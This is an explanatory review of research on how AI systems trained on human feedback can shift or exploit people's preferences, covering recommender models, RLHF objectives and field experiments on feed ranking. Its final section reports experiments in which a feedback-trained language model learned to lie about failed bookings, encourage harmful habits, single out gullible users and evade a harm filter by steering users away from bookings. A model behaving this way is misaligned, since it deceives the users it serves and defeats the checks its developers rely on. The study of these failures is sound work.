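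The model also includes only reachable cognitive states, those with some chance of occurring under at least one policy. This excludes the perfectly informed and calm version of Bob whom some philosophers would make the judge. Carroll and colleagues restrict the model for simplicity and argue that including ideal states would require even more moral judgements. It would also make full agreement harder to reach, because a policy would have to be optimal for one more evaluator.

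The restriction to reachable cognitive states offers limited protection, because it still includes states that the system could produce only by manipulating Bob. These count equally with his natural state in the test for normative ambiguity. A more persuasive system can usually produce more such states, including some in which Bob would approve of almost anything.

Finally, people in a DR-MDP cannot directly state how they feel about being influenced. R_θ evaluates the action and the world state before and after it, but not the change in a person's cognitive state. Natural Bob's −100 applies to showing him conspiracy content, whether or not it changes his mind. If the same content only sometimes changed his mind, he couldn't score the two outcomes differently unless the world state recorded which one had occurred.

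People do hold views of this kind. In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively advances a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others feared bias. Open advocacy is a narrower issue than gradual changes in taste, but the objection about making one's own decisions applies to both.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting reward functions evaluate transitions between cognitive states. They also note that the existing model may be able to express such preferences if the world state contains enough information to recover θ. Either approach would let natural Bob object to being converted without minding the content itself. But influenced Bob could also object to being converted back, so the designer would still have to choose between them.

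## What do current training methods reward when preferences can be influenced?

Training usually maximises the sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over H steps, where H, the optimisation horizon, is the number of future steps whose reward counts. In a DR-MDP, this sum is incomplete until someone specifies whose reward function to use. Developers rarely specify this, but they settle it in practice by choosing whom to ask for feedback and when. Kanwal and Tran interpret Carroll and colleagues' analysis as showing that each alignment method implicitly favours a person's preferences at a different time.

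### Scoring each step by the person's views at the time

Developers who train a recommender with reinforcement learning usually count engagement, such as a click, as the reward for showing an item. Users click according to the views they hold at that moment, so the system maximises the expected value of Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where θₜ is the user's cognitive state at step t and the sum covers all H steps. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective. The clicks express the user's views at the time whether developers train on logs of past clicks or on a simulated user that imitates them.

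In Bob's example, this objective favours influencing him if the horizon is at least three steps. He starts with his natural views, so showing him conspiracy content gives a reward of −100 at the first step. He is a conspiracy theorist from then on, and each later showing gives a reward of 100. Showing the content at every step therefore yields a total of 100H − 200 over H steps, compared with 10H for doing nothing. Doing nothing has the higher total after two steps (20 versus 0), but influence has the higher total after three (100 versus 30) and after ten (800 versus 100).

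If Bob hated the content more, influencing him would still earn more total reward eventually, but it would take longer. With a first-step penalty of 1,000, this would happen at the thirteenth step. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of DR-MDPs, influence always becomes optimal over a long enough horizon if it raises the long-run average reward.

A defender of real-time reward could accept this outcome because Bob is pleased at nine of the ten steps, and it seems reasonable that the person living through a moment should be the one to judge it. Carroll and colleagues reply that this defence depends on two contested assumptions: that a person's good is a sum over time, and that scores from different cognitive states are on the same scale.

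Another example shows how much the result depends on putting scores from different states on a common scale. In an ordinary state, a person gives inaction 5 and influence 0. In an elevated state, which follows each step of influence, the same person gives inaction 25 and influence 20. The person prefers inaction by 5 points in both states, so there is no normative ambiguity. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50. A policy that influences the person for nine steps and stops at the tenth earns 185, because nine of the ten steps are scored in the elevated state. Maximizing real-time reward therefore selects a policy that the person would reject in either state.

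Someone might still favour the elevated state because everything in it scores higher. Carroll and colleagues would defer to the person, whose judgements agree across the two states. The higher scores may also be impossible to detect. A system can add up clicks and star ratings across cognitive states, but comparisons between responses to the same prompt reveal only differences in reward. Those differences are identical in the two states here, so comparisons would provide no evidence for the extra 20 points. If a reward model did assign higher scores in one state, that would be an accident of how developers fitted it.

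### Scoring every step by the person's initial views

Developers could instead fit a reward model to a person's judgements before the interaction starts and ignore any later change in what the person wants. They would then train the system to score highly on this model over many steps. The objective, which Carroll and colleagues call initial reward, is Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where θ₀ is the person's initial cognitive state. Making the person easier to please no longer raises the total, so the incentive to influence them may seem to have gone.

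If Bob starts with his natural views, the best policy under this objective is to do nothing. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers first meet him, the best policy is to show him conspiracy content at every step. If he returns to his natural views by chance halfway through, the system shows him the content again, and the objective counts this as another 100, although Bob would now give it −100.

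Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The system keeps a person's preferences as they were when the reward was learned, or changes them back. The term is adapted from "value lock-in", which usually refers to advanced AI fixing a whole society's values in place. Periodic retraining may not help, because Bob, once locked in, will keep asking for the same things.

The developers of a therapy chatbot might learn a personal reward model from the current preferences of a user called Charlie, then train the chatbot over long simulated conversations to maximise that model's score. If Charlie initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them by himself. His ratings might look stable throughout, and a developer could conclude that the chatbot had not influenced his preferences when it had actually prevented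 them from changing.

Lock-in can also work by limiting what people try. In the Overcooked example, doing a task makes the human player enjoy it more. Suppose the player at first cares only about the score and about delivering plates, and wanders into a corner that has only onions. Carrying one back would add to the score with little effort, but it would also move θ from 0 to 0.5, making the player want to spend more time on onions. A robot that maximises initial reward would block the player from picking up or delivering the onion.

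Maximizing initial reward can also push people away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He doesn't pursue this on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If it does, he becomes a poet and finds that he dislikes it.

The initial-reward objective scores Derek's whole life by the standards of ambitious Derek, so the optimal policy is to make him a poet and keep him one. Unhappy Derek rates each step of that life at −10, for a total of −1,000 over a hundred steps. Unhappy Derek's ratings don't count toward this objective, so the same policy would be optimal even if he rated every step at −1,000. A developer who chose this objective to leave people's preferences alone would end up with an assistant that changed Derek's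 preferences and made him miserable.

An assistant optimizing initial reward would hold Derek to his ambition even if it was a passing enthusiasm, and nothing he learned from being a poet could release him from it. This would be fair if he meant the ambition to bind his later self, as Alice seems to have meant her instruction about food. One could then argue that he accepted the unhappiness in advance, as people do when they take up hard vocations, and he might resent an assistant that gave up at the first complaint.

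### Scoring everything by the person's final views

Developers can also ask for a judgement at the end, when the person has seen the outcome and had time to think. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting objective "final reward". It is Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where θ_H is the person's cognitive state after the last step.

Under this objective, influencing Bob yields more reward than doing nothing, even over a single step. If the system shows him conspiracy content, he is a conspiracy theorist by the time he gives his rating, so he gives 100. If it does nothing, he gives 10. Over ten steps, showing the content every time yields a total of 1,000, which is 200 more than under real-time reward, because Bob approves of the first showing in hindsight.

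The best policy for Derek under final reward is for the assistant to motivate him at every step except the last. His old ambition then returns, and he judges his time as a poet by it. His unhappiness along the way does not count.

Standard RLHF resembles final reward because raters compare responses after reading them. Each token (a word or part of a word) can count as one step, so raters choose after the last step, when the response has already had whatever effect it will have on their beliefs and mood. Suppose Alice asks whether a worrying test result matters. One response explains the risk and admits some uncertainty, while another confidently and wrongly says that the result is harmless. A rater who believes the second response will judge both responses based on that belief, and may prefer the second because it seems more accurate and kinder. Training then makes such responses more likely.

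Carroll and colleagues mention that a model could win such comparisons by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear, fits this account. The model doesn't have to plan beyond its current response to use these tactics.

During training, the AI can influence the rater, who is often a paid annotator and not the user. Carroll and colleagues note that the AI's direct incentive is then to influence the annotator, and they leave open how this incentive carries over to other people. It probably carries over to the extent that users respond to reassurance and confidence as annotators do.

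### How well the objectives match real training

Which objective a training method matches depends on when people give feedback, how many steps ahead the training looks, and what counts as a step. Carroll and colleagues suggest the following correspondences.

| Training method | Whose views score each step | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|
| A recommender learns from clicks over many steps | The user's at each click | Real-time reward |
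| A user rates every reply, and training maximises the total for the conversation | The user's at each reply | Real-time reward |
| A user rates the whole conversation when it ends | The user's at the end | Final reward |
| Annotators compare finished responses, with each token as a step | The annotator's after reading | Final reward |
| Annotators compare finished responses, with each whole response as a step | The annotator's at that step | Myopic reward, with a horizon of one step |
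| Developers learn a reward model first, then optimise it over long conversations | The person's before the interaction | Initial reward |

Standard RLHF appears under two labels, depending on which views annotators use to judge a response. If they use the views they held before reading it, natural Bob's score for conspiracy content is −100 and the system should not show it. If they use the views they hold afterwards, the score is 100 and the system should show it. How much a response changes the standard raters use to judge it is an empirical question.

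A single response can easily give a rater a false belief or improve their mood, but it seldom changes what they care about. The final-reward reading is therefore quite convincing for deception and flattery, but much less so for lasting changes in values. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that treating each token as a chance to change the rater's preferences somewhat stretches the interpretation.

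For recommenders, the real-time reading is better supported, since a click comes from the user at that moment. But Carroll and colleagues reported in 2024 that most deployed recommenders looked only one step ahead, and the calculation for Bob requires looking at least three steps ahead. The initial-reward reading had the least basis in practice at the time, because it described a plausible but not usual way to train language models over long conversations.

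All these matches also rely on simplifying assumptions, similar to those needed to learn a DR-MDP from data. One is that the system can infer the cognitive state of whoever gives the feedback from the information it has. It may be able to infer a good deal about a user from a long viewing history, but it can usually infer nothing about an annotator from the chat transcript they rate.

When these assumptions fail, the reward model blends the judgements of many people in different cognitive states. According to Carroll and colleagues, training on this blend is like maximising one fixed reward function that may not belong to anybody. This could still create incentives to influence people, and they think an arbitrary blend is unlikely to balance a person's different selves correctly. They therefore consider the correspondences they draw a favourable interpretation of current practice.

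That argument makes it hard to dismiss the problem by questioning the assumptions, but it also weakens the predictions. With a blended reward model, a developer cannot predict from the formalism alone whether the system will flatter people, entrench their views or leave them much as they were.

### Training over whole conversations

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues wrote that developers might use real-time feedback over several conversation turns, but did not present this as a known common practice. Researchers have since begun to train assistants this way, usually with language models playing the user. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) explains that real users produce the most natural conversations, but experiments with them are hard to scale and reproduce.

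*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) comes close to real-time reward by training an assistant to maximise its average rating across the turns of a conversation. Assistants performed better and needed much less computation to train when the ratings came from the simulated user rather than an external judge. If the simulated user's standards can shift during a conversation, an early turn that lowers them can raise every later rating. The evaluation used 1,024 tasks with checklists of 10 to 12 requirements each, which can show that a response left something out but probably not that the assistant made its user easier to please.

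The strength of this incentive depends on how easily simulated users change their minds. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) rewards simulated users for staying close to a goal given at the start. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an AI judge to train simulated users to stay consistent with an assigned persona. An assistant trained with such users gains little by changing their minds, which weakens the real-time incentive. However, the training becomes more like initial reward, because the goal written at the start still defines success. It also gives the assistant little experience with people like Charlie, who may have good reason to change.

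*TRACER* (2026) simulates a more changeable user. The simulator learns from annotated human dialogues and updates a score for the user's intent at each turn until the user converts, drops out or reaches the turn limit. The researchers train only the simulator and keep the assistant fixed, so their experiment does not train an assistant to persuade anyone. But a developer who later rewarded an assistant for conversions in this environment would give it a model of how its words change people's intentions.

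Developers can also make training depend less on user approval. In *MIMESIS* (2026), an assistant holds complete conversations with a simulated user and receives rewards for the task. If that reward depends only on whether the assistant completed the task, pleasing the user does not increase it. The simulated user still influences training, because the method turns its thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual responses.

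AI graders can weaken the assistant's incentive to influence the user but strengthen its incentive to influence the grader, which a persuasive response might sway. If a grader applies a fixed list of criteria to a conversation, the assistant gains nothing by changing the user's standards, although criteria based on the user's first request could lock in that request even if the user later wants something else. AI graders also fit one assumption of the final-reward reading of RLHF better than human raters do, namely that every rater approaches each response in the same cognitive state. Human annotators get tired and carry impressions from one response to the next, while an AI grader with fixed weights and no memory starts each response in the same state.

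Memory lets an assistant's influence extend beyond one conversation. An assistant with a long record of a user has more information about their cognitive state, which makes it more realistic to assume that the system knows that state. A change it causes in the user in March could also improve its ratings in June. Training rewards the March behavior for June's ratings only if it assigns credit across conversations instead of learning from each one separately.

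Stored preferences can also cause something like lock-in without further training. An assistant that keeps acting on a profile from its first week with a user serves that user's initial preferences, much as a system trained on initial reward would.

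## Do recommender systems learn to shift their users' preferences?

A recommender that learns from clicks over many steps most closely matches the real-time reward objective, under which influencing Bob is worthwhile from the third step onwards. That calculation assumed the designer knows how Bob changes, but a real platform has only a record of what it showed people and what they picked. Carroll and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to use such a record to estimate, before deployment, how a new recommender would shift its users' preferences.

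### Estimating the shift before deployment

The method represents each item of content as a list of numbers, x, and a user's preferences at step t as another list, uₜ. The item's value to the user is the dot product uₜ·x, the sum of the products of their matching entries. In the experiments, each list has two entries whose squares add up to 1, so preferences and items are directions on a circle. An item's value is 1 if it points the same way as the user's preferences, 0 if it is at right angles to them, and −1 if it points the opposite way.

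At each step the recommender shows a slate of items and the user picks one. The method assumes that the probability of picking an item is proportional to its share of the slate multiplied by e^(β uₜ·x), where β sets how consistently people choose what they value. If β is 4, a user is about 55 times as likely to pick an item worth 1 as an equally common item worth 0. If β is 1, the ratio is less than 3. Some assumption of this kind is hard to avoid, since the same clicks could come from mild tastes and careful choices or from strong tastes and careless choices.

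A neural network then learns how preferences change. It takes a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over their next preferences. The choice rule converts this distribution into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit users' actual choices, so it doesn't require observing preferences directly.

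To test a new recommender, developers start with a real user's history and let the recommender produce a slate. They draw a simulated choice from the network's prediction, add the slate and the choice to the history, and repeat. Averaging many runs gives an estimate of how that user's preferences would change. Because the old recommender may already have shifted users' preferences, Carroll and colleagues also train one network to infer a user's initial preferences from later choices, and another to simulate how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

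### Safe shifts and the penalty

An estimate of how a recommender will change users' preferences doesn't show whether the change is good. Carroll and colleagues name a few changes that they trust not to be very harmful, which they call safe shifts, and flag any recommender that changes preferences in ways far from these. This lets them avoid defining which changes are good.

They use two safe shifts. One is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the "natural" shift, ideally the way preferences would develop if the user could see and take in all the available content. No user can do this, so they instead use the shift that occurs under a recommender that chooses content at random. This random recommender plays the same role as the inaction policy in the later DR-MDP paper.

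The distance between the shift a recommender π causes and a safe shift is

D = Σ E[uₜ^π·xₜ − uₜ^safe·xₜ],

where xₜ is the item the user picks under π, uₜ^π is the preferences they have by then, and uₜ^safe is the preferences they would have had under the safe shift. Suppose a recommender has turned a gardening enthusiast into a fan of conspiracy videos. If a video is worth 0.9 to them now and would have been worth −0.2 by their safe preferences, that step adds 1.1 to the distance. The measure only registers changes that affect how good the chosen items look. A user whose tastes have changed a great deal adds nothing if the items happen to suit both sets of preferences equally well.

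The training objective is the engagement total minus ν₁ times the distance from initial preferences and minus ν₂ times the distance from natural preferences. Both distances include the engagement total, so the objective simplifies to a weighted sum of three scores for the same items. The items are scored by the preferences the recommender induced (weight 1 − ν₁ − ν₂), by initial preferences (weight ν₁), and by natural preferences (weight ν₂). The experiments weight all three scores equally.

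### What the simulated recommenders did

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because they could check its estimates against true preferences only in simulation. The users' preferences start around 130° on the circle. At each step, users tend to adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences. They choose most consistently when their preferences are near 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement from them there. This builds in Russell's idea that recommenders can get more clicks from predictable users. With random content, the users' preferences drift the other way, towards 80°.

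The table gives total scores for recommenders trained over a long horizon. In the first two rows, training used the true rules by which users change, and in the last two it used the network's learned approximation of them. All the scores were calculated using the true rules.

| Training | By induced preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
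| Known dynamics, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Learned dynamics, no penalty | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Learned dynamics, penalty | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

With known dynamics and no penalty, the recommender drove users into one region of the circle and then served them content for that region. Users valued this content highly, at 7.49, so a platform that tracked only engagement would have counted the result as a success. By the users' initial preferences, the total value of the same items was near zero, and by the preferences they would have developed with random content, it was negative.

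The penalised recommender chose items that score well by all three standards, but it lost 2.21 points of engagement, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company that sells advertising might consider it large. The large rise in the last column is less impressive because training maximised that sum. The rise does show that a compromise between the three standards was possible in this environment, but designers still have to use their judgement to choose the standards.

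The penalised recommender's items also suit users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), which suggests a tendency towards reward lock-in. Carroll and colleagues say they do not want a system that keeps preferences static. The natural-shift term should counteract the influence of initial preferences, but in these results it did not fully offset it.

A real developer would have to rely on the network's estimates for evaluation as well as training. In the experiment, those estimates correctly ranked both penalised recommenders above both unpenalised ones. However, they were too high for the recommenders that shifted users most. The estimated sum was 8.91 instead of 6.33 for the first row, and 7.17 instead of 3.36 for the third. The network also estimated the value of the first recommender's items, judged by natural preferences, at 2.05, when it was −1.09. So the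 method seems more dependable for comparing candidate recommenders than for certifying that a single one is safe.

These results don't show that any real recommender shifts preferences. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which long-horizon training would lead the recommender to do so, and they expect real people to change in more complicated ways, for instance because their beliefs about the world change. Much of the training data also came from nearly random feeds, which made natural shifts easier to learn than they might be from a platform's own logs.

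### A recommender that polarises its users first

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) defines a strategy that such a system might learn. A recommender exploits "user tampering" if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations could not affect preferences. This definition separates a learned strategy from the side effect that reallyeli described, because a recommender that shows extreme posts only to get today's clicks would still show them if they could not change users' preferences.

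In their simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user. Each time, it chooses a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source and earns 1 if the user clicks. It tracks how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked. The user's leanings are represented by three click probabilities, which the recommender cannot observe directly. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. Whenever a left-wing user gets a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that is above 1 on average, up to a ceiling of 75%. Right-wing users' probability of clicking on right-wing posts changes in the same way when they get a left-wing post. Centrists do not change.

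Suppose, for illustration, that the factor is always 1.1. If the recommender shows the strong left user 30 left-wing posts, it gets 12 clicks on average. If it shows seven right-wing posts first, it gets only 0.7 clicks from them on average, but they raise the probability of a click on a left-wing post to the ceiling. The remaining 23 posts, all left-wing, then get an average of 17.25 clicks, for a total of nearly 18. A recommender that maximized only the chance of the next click would never show the first right-wing post.

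Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation by trial and error. They used the basic version instead of the deep neural networks common in industry because it provably converges on the best policy. The training population had five users, from strong left to strong right. With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these got few clicks. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the users now liked more than before. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped, and the centrist got content that matched their initial tastes. The pattern also appeared with four types of user that were not in the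 training population.

Showing a left-wing user a run of right-wing posts that they mostly ignore is a learned strategy by the paper's definition, because there would be no reason to do it if the recommender couldn't change users' preferences. The recommender's behavior also varied with whether a user could be influenced, which is hard to explain as a by-product of optimizing for clicks.

But a much cruder recommender earned similar rewards. It chose posts at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with the source that had the highest click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans infer that safer policies can perform about as well, and they worry that training kept converging on the unsafe one. The comparison is imperfect, because about a third of the random posts come from the opposing side and polarise users by accident.

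The result also depends on the assumption that opposing content polarises people. Kasirzadeh and Evans base this on a 2018 study by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. Other experiments have found the opposite, including one in which people who subscribed to news outlets from the other side became slightly less polarised. If opposing posts made users less polarised, this strategy would fail, although a recommender could still shift their preferences in some other way. The simulation shows that standard training can find such a strategy when a simple one exists. Finding one would be far harder with millions of items and users who also change for many other reasons.

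### Does feed ranking change real people?

Recent field experiments show that changing how a feed is ranked can change users' attitudes, usually by small amounts. In several of these experiments, researchers rather than a platform chose the changes.

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025). A browser extension used a language model to find political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, it moved these posts down in some feeds and added more of them to others. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who saw fewer such posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder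 than theirs. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals that come close to zero.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a larger and longer test, with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. It compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives, which promoted, for example, posts with compassion and reasoning or news from a range of reliable outlets. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation, meaning warmth towards one's own party and dislike of the other, by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between users' warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. Neither empathy between groups nor support for partisan violence changed detectably. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the effect might have been larger if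 the ranking had also changed on users' phones.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which video recommendations had even less effect. The 8,883 participants used a site built to imitate YouTube. In three of the experiments, people chose up to five videos on gun control or the minimum wage. For some, three of every four recommendations shared the slant of the video they had just watched, while others got an even split. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. The fourth experiment assigned people sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, and it found no substantial effect either. The results cannot rule out slow change, because each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, or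 effects on a small group of susceptible people.

All three studies test whether a change in content changes people, but they don't measure what a platform's own algorithm does to its users. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by using X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of the accounts each user followed. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

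Among users who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved an index of views on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Affective polarisation and party identification did not change. Among users who had previously used the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election also found no effect on political attitudes from replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed.

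Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises partly because the algorithm changes whom people follow. Users who switched to it were more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. After the experiment, these users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of users who had never switched. Different kinds of people may also choose different feeds, and the experiment could not fully separate this from the algorithm's effect.

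If the explanation is right, using a chronological feed as the baseline would understate the algorithm's influence on people who have used it for years, because their chronological feeds still contain accounts that the algorithm introduced. This is a practical reason to estimate what users would have been like if they had never used the recommender, as Carroll and colleagues try to do.

### Strategy or side effect?

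None of these field experiments shows that a recommender learned to change its users because changed users are easier to satisfy. The experiment with X's own algorithm shows influence in the DR-MDP sense, relative to a chronological feed, but optimising for immediate engagement could explain it. When Gauthier and colleagues compared the first 100 posts participants would see in each feed, posts in the algorithmic feed had on average nearly five times as many likes. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear there, and posts from news organisations were 58% less likely. An algorithm that selected posts only for their likelihood of getting a reaction could produce the same mixture, and so could one that reflected its owner's politics.

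A change in whom people follow also doesn't clearly show that their preferences changed. As zdgroff noted about recommended channels, people may only have discovered something that already suited their tastes.

Side effects of this kind could still be serious. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) models a feedback loop in which personalised ranking by engagement makes an audience more polarised over time. A popularity-based ranking can do this without predicting how its users will change. The term "auto-induced distributional shift" refers to a system's effect on the population or data it later encounters, and covers both such loops and learned strategies.

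There is also some evidence that platforms do not profit from the polarisation they cause. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the less polarising feeds reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. If X's algorithm had been keeping people on the site by polarising them, six months of milder content would probably have reduced their use. This evidence is indirect, because the alternative feeds also changed much else and users reported slightly worse experiences with them. But it suggests that X's ranking was not close to the best possible policy even for engagement, which makes it less likely that the ranking had learned a subtle long-term strategy.

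A direct test would check whether the recommender shows people content that the platform's own model expects them to ignore, mainly when it can shift their preferences, and then gets more clicks from them later, as the simulated recommender did in its second quarter. Outside researchers can record feeds and survey users, but they would also need the platform's click predictions to tell when the recommender was giving up clicks early on. Ordinary exploration also shows people things they may not like, so the platform would have to retrain the recommender on simulated users whose tastes stay fixed and check whether the pattern disappears.

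## Do language models learn to manipulate the people who rate them?

A recommender can only choose among existing items, but a chat assistant writes its own replies, so it has many more ways to win users' approval. Many assistants let users rate each reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Companies have good reasons to train on these ratings, which cost nothing to collect and come from the people the product is meant to please.

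By 2023, researchers had documented sycophancy in language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training directly on users' approval could lead to worse behaviour. They call a user "gameable" if a model can get positive feedback from that user by harmful means, such as lying or encouraging an addiction.

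### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad, because real users seldom compare two replies to the same message.

In each round, the model talked with simulated users. A second language model took the user's perspective and rated every reply from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, so 160 conversations produced ten examples of each. KTO then trained the model to give more replies like the good examples and fewer like the bad ones. The next round started with the updated model, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

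The experiments used four settings, with 28 variants in total and about 128,000 opening situations. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges. In the first set of runs, every user was gameable.

In the therapy setting, users described a harmful habit they were tempted to indulge and highly rated replies that supported them. One user, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction, was thinking of selling medicine from her workplace to pay for tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her on how to hide the missing stock.

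In the booking setting, the model's booking tool always returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give low ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the user should book at all, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

Users in the political setting asked leading questions. The model already tended to agree with them before training, and afterwards it agreed with even the most extreme views. When asked whether violence is sometimes necessary in politics, it answered yes and praised Stalin.

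The fourth setting, action advice, involved people undecided about a risky step, such as a transplant patient thinking of skipping a dose of medication. A language model estimated how likely the user was to take the step after reading the reply. Users who took it had a good experience in the simulation, which could raise their later ratings. The model being trained learned to leave out the dangers, and many more users took the step.

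Before training, the model nearly always behaved acceptably outside the political setting, except in some of its action advice. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Training might not have produced it, because KTO can only reinforce replies that the model happens to produce, and safety training had made the most rewarded replies unlikely. But repeated selection seems to have built the behaviour up from small random differences in how accommodating the replies were.

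### Targeting a small minority

Most people who ask a therapist for help with an addiction probably don't want encouragement to continue. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with a mix of users. Gameable users still rewarded validation, while the others rewarded honest and constructive replies. The model also saw notes on each user, as an assistant with a memory feature would. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

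Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and act harmfully towards them, while treating everyone else appropriately. In one comparison, a restaurant owner called Mateo asks for help with his anger in two conversations that are identical except for the character traits in the notes. The model praises him for acknowledging the harm he is causing when the notes describe him as independent, but when they describe him as gullible, it tells him that his staff and family are weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

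An example with invented ratings shows why training favours manipulating only the users who are gameable. Suppose an independent user rates an honest reply 8 and a validating reply 2, while a gameable user rates them 5 and 9. If 2% of users are gameable, a model that is honest with everyone averages 7.94, and one that validates everyone averages 2.14. A model that validates only the gameable users averages 8.02. A company that watched the average would see satisfaction rise by 1% and have no reason to suspect that the model was harming anyone.

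The model treated the gameable minority almost the same way regardless of its size. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, the researchers suggest that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share of the training data, just as a model can learn about Paris even if much less than 5% of its training data is about Paris. If so, a product with hundreds of millions of users could supply enough examples even if gameable users were very rare.

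In further runs with half the users gameable, Williams and colleagues varied the clues to which users these were. In one run, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target gameable users faster than when the notes described them as gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" initially made the safety-trained model more careful. In another run, there were no notes and the opening messages contained no clues, so the model had to work out during the conversation which users were gameable. It then made many more mistakes, acting harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

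Targeted manipulation depends on what the model knows about the person giving feedback. With anonymous paid annotators, it can exploit only the weaknesses they share. Williams and colleagues compare the targeting to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue triggers. Attackers normally plant backdoors on purpose, but this behaviour arose from ordinary personalisation.

### Safety data and filters

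One way developers could try to keep the benefits of user feedback while blocking the harm is to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. The researchers tested this and found that it barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data.

They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, review the conversations and remove harmful ones before the model could learn from them. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version removed it reliably. The filtering failed in two ways.

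In the therapy setting, the model became harmful even though the filter recognised harmful replies well and eventually rejected almost all the conversations. The conversations that passed were mild, but the slightly more indulgent replies among them got higher ratings. In their post, the researchers suggest that the model extrapolated from this difference to extreme replies it had never been rewarded for. If they are right, removing every harmful example is not enough, and developers would also have to make sure that, among acceptable replies, users don't consistently prefer the ones that lean towards harm.

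In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. When someone wanted a weekend pass to an international film festival and the tool failed, the model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The filter let replies like this through even though its instructions explicitly warned that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

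The second failure may be worse for users than having no filter. A person with a false booking confirmation will eventually find out, but a person who has lost interest in a festival may never learn that the booking tool was broken. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the work, Carroll calls fixing these failures a game of whack-a-mole, because removing one form of manipulation leaves the incentive in place and the next form may be harder to detect.

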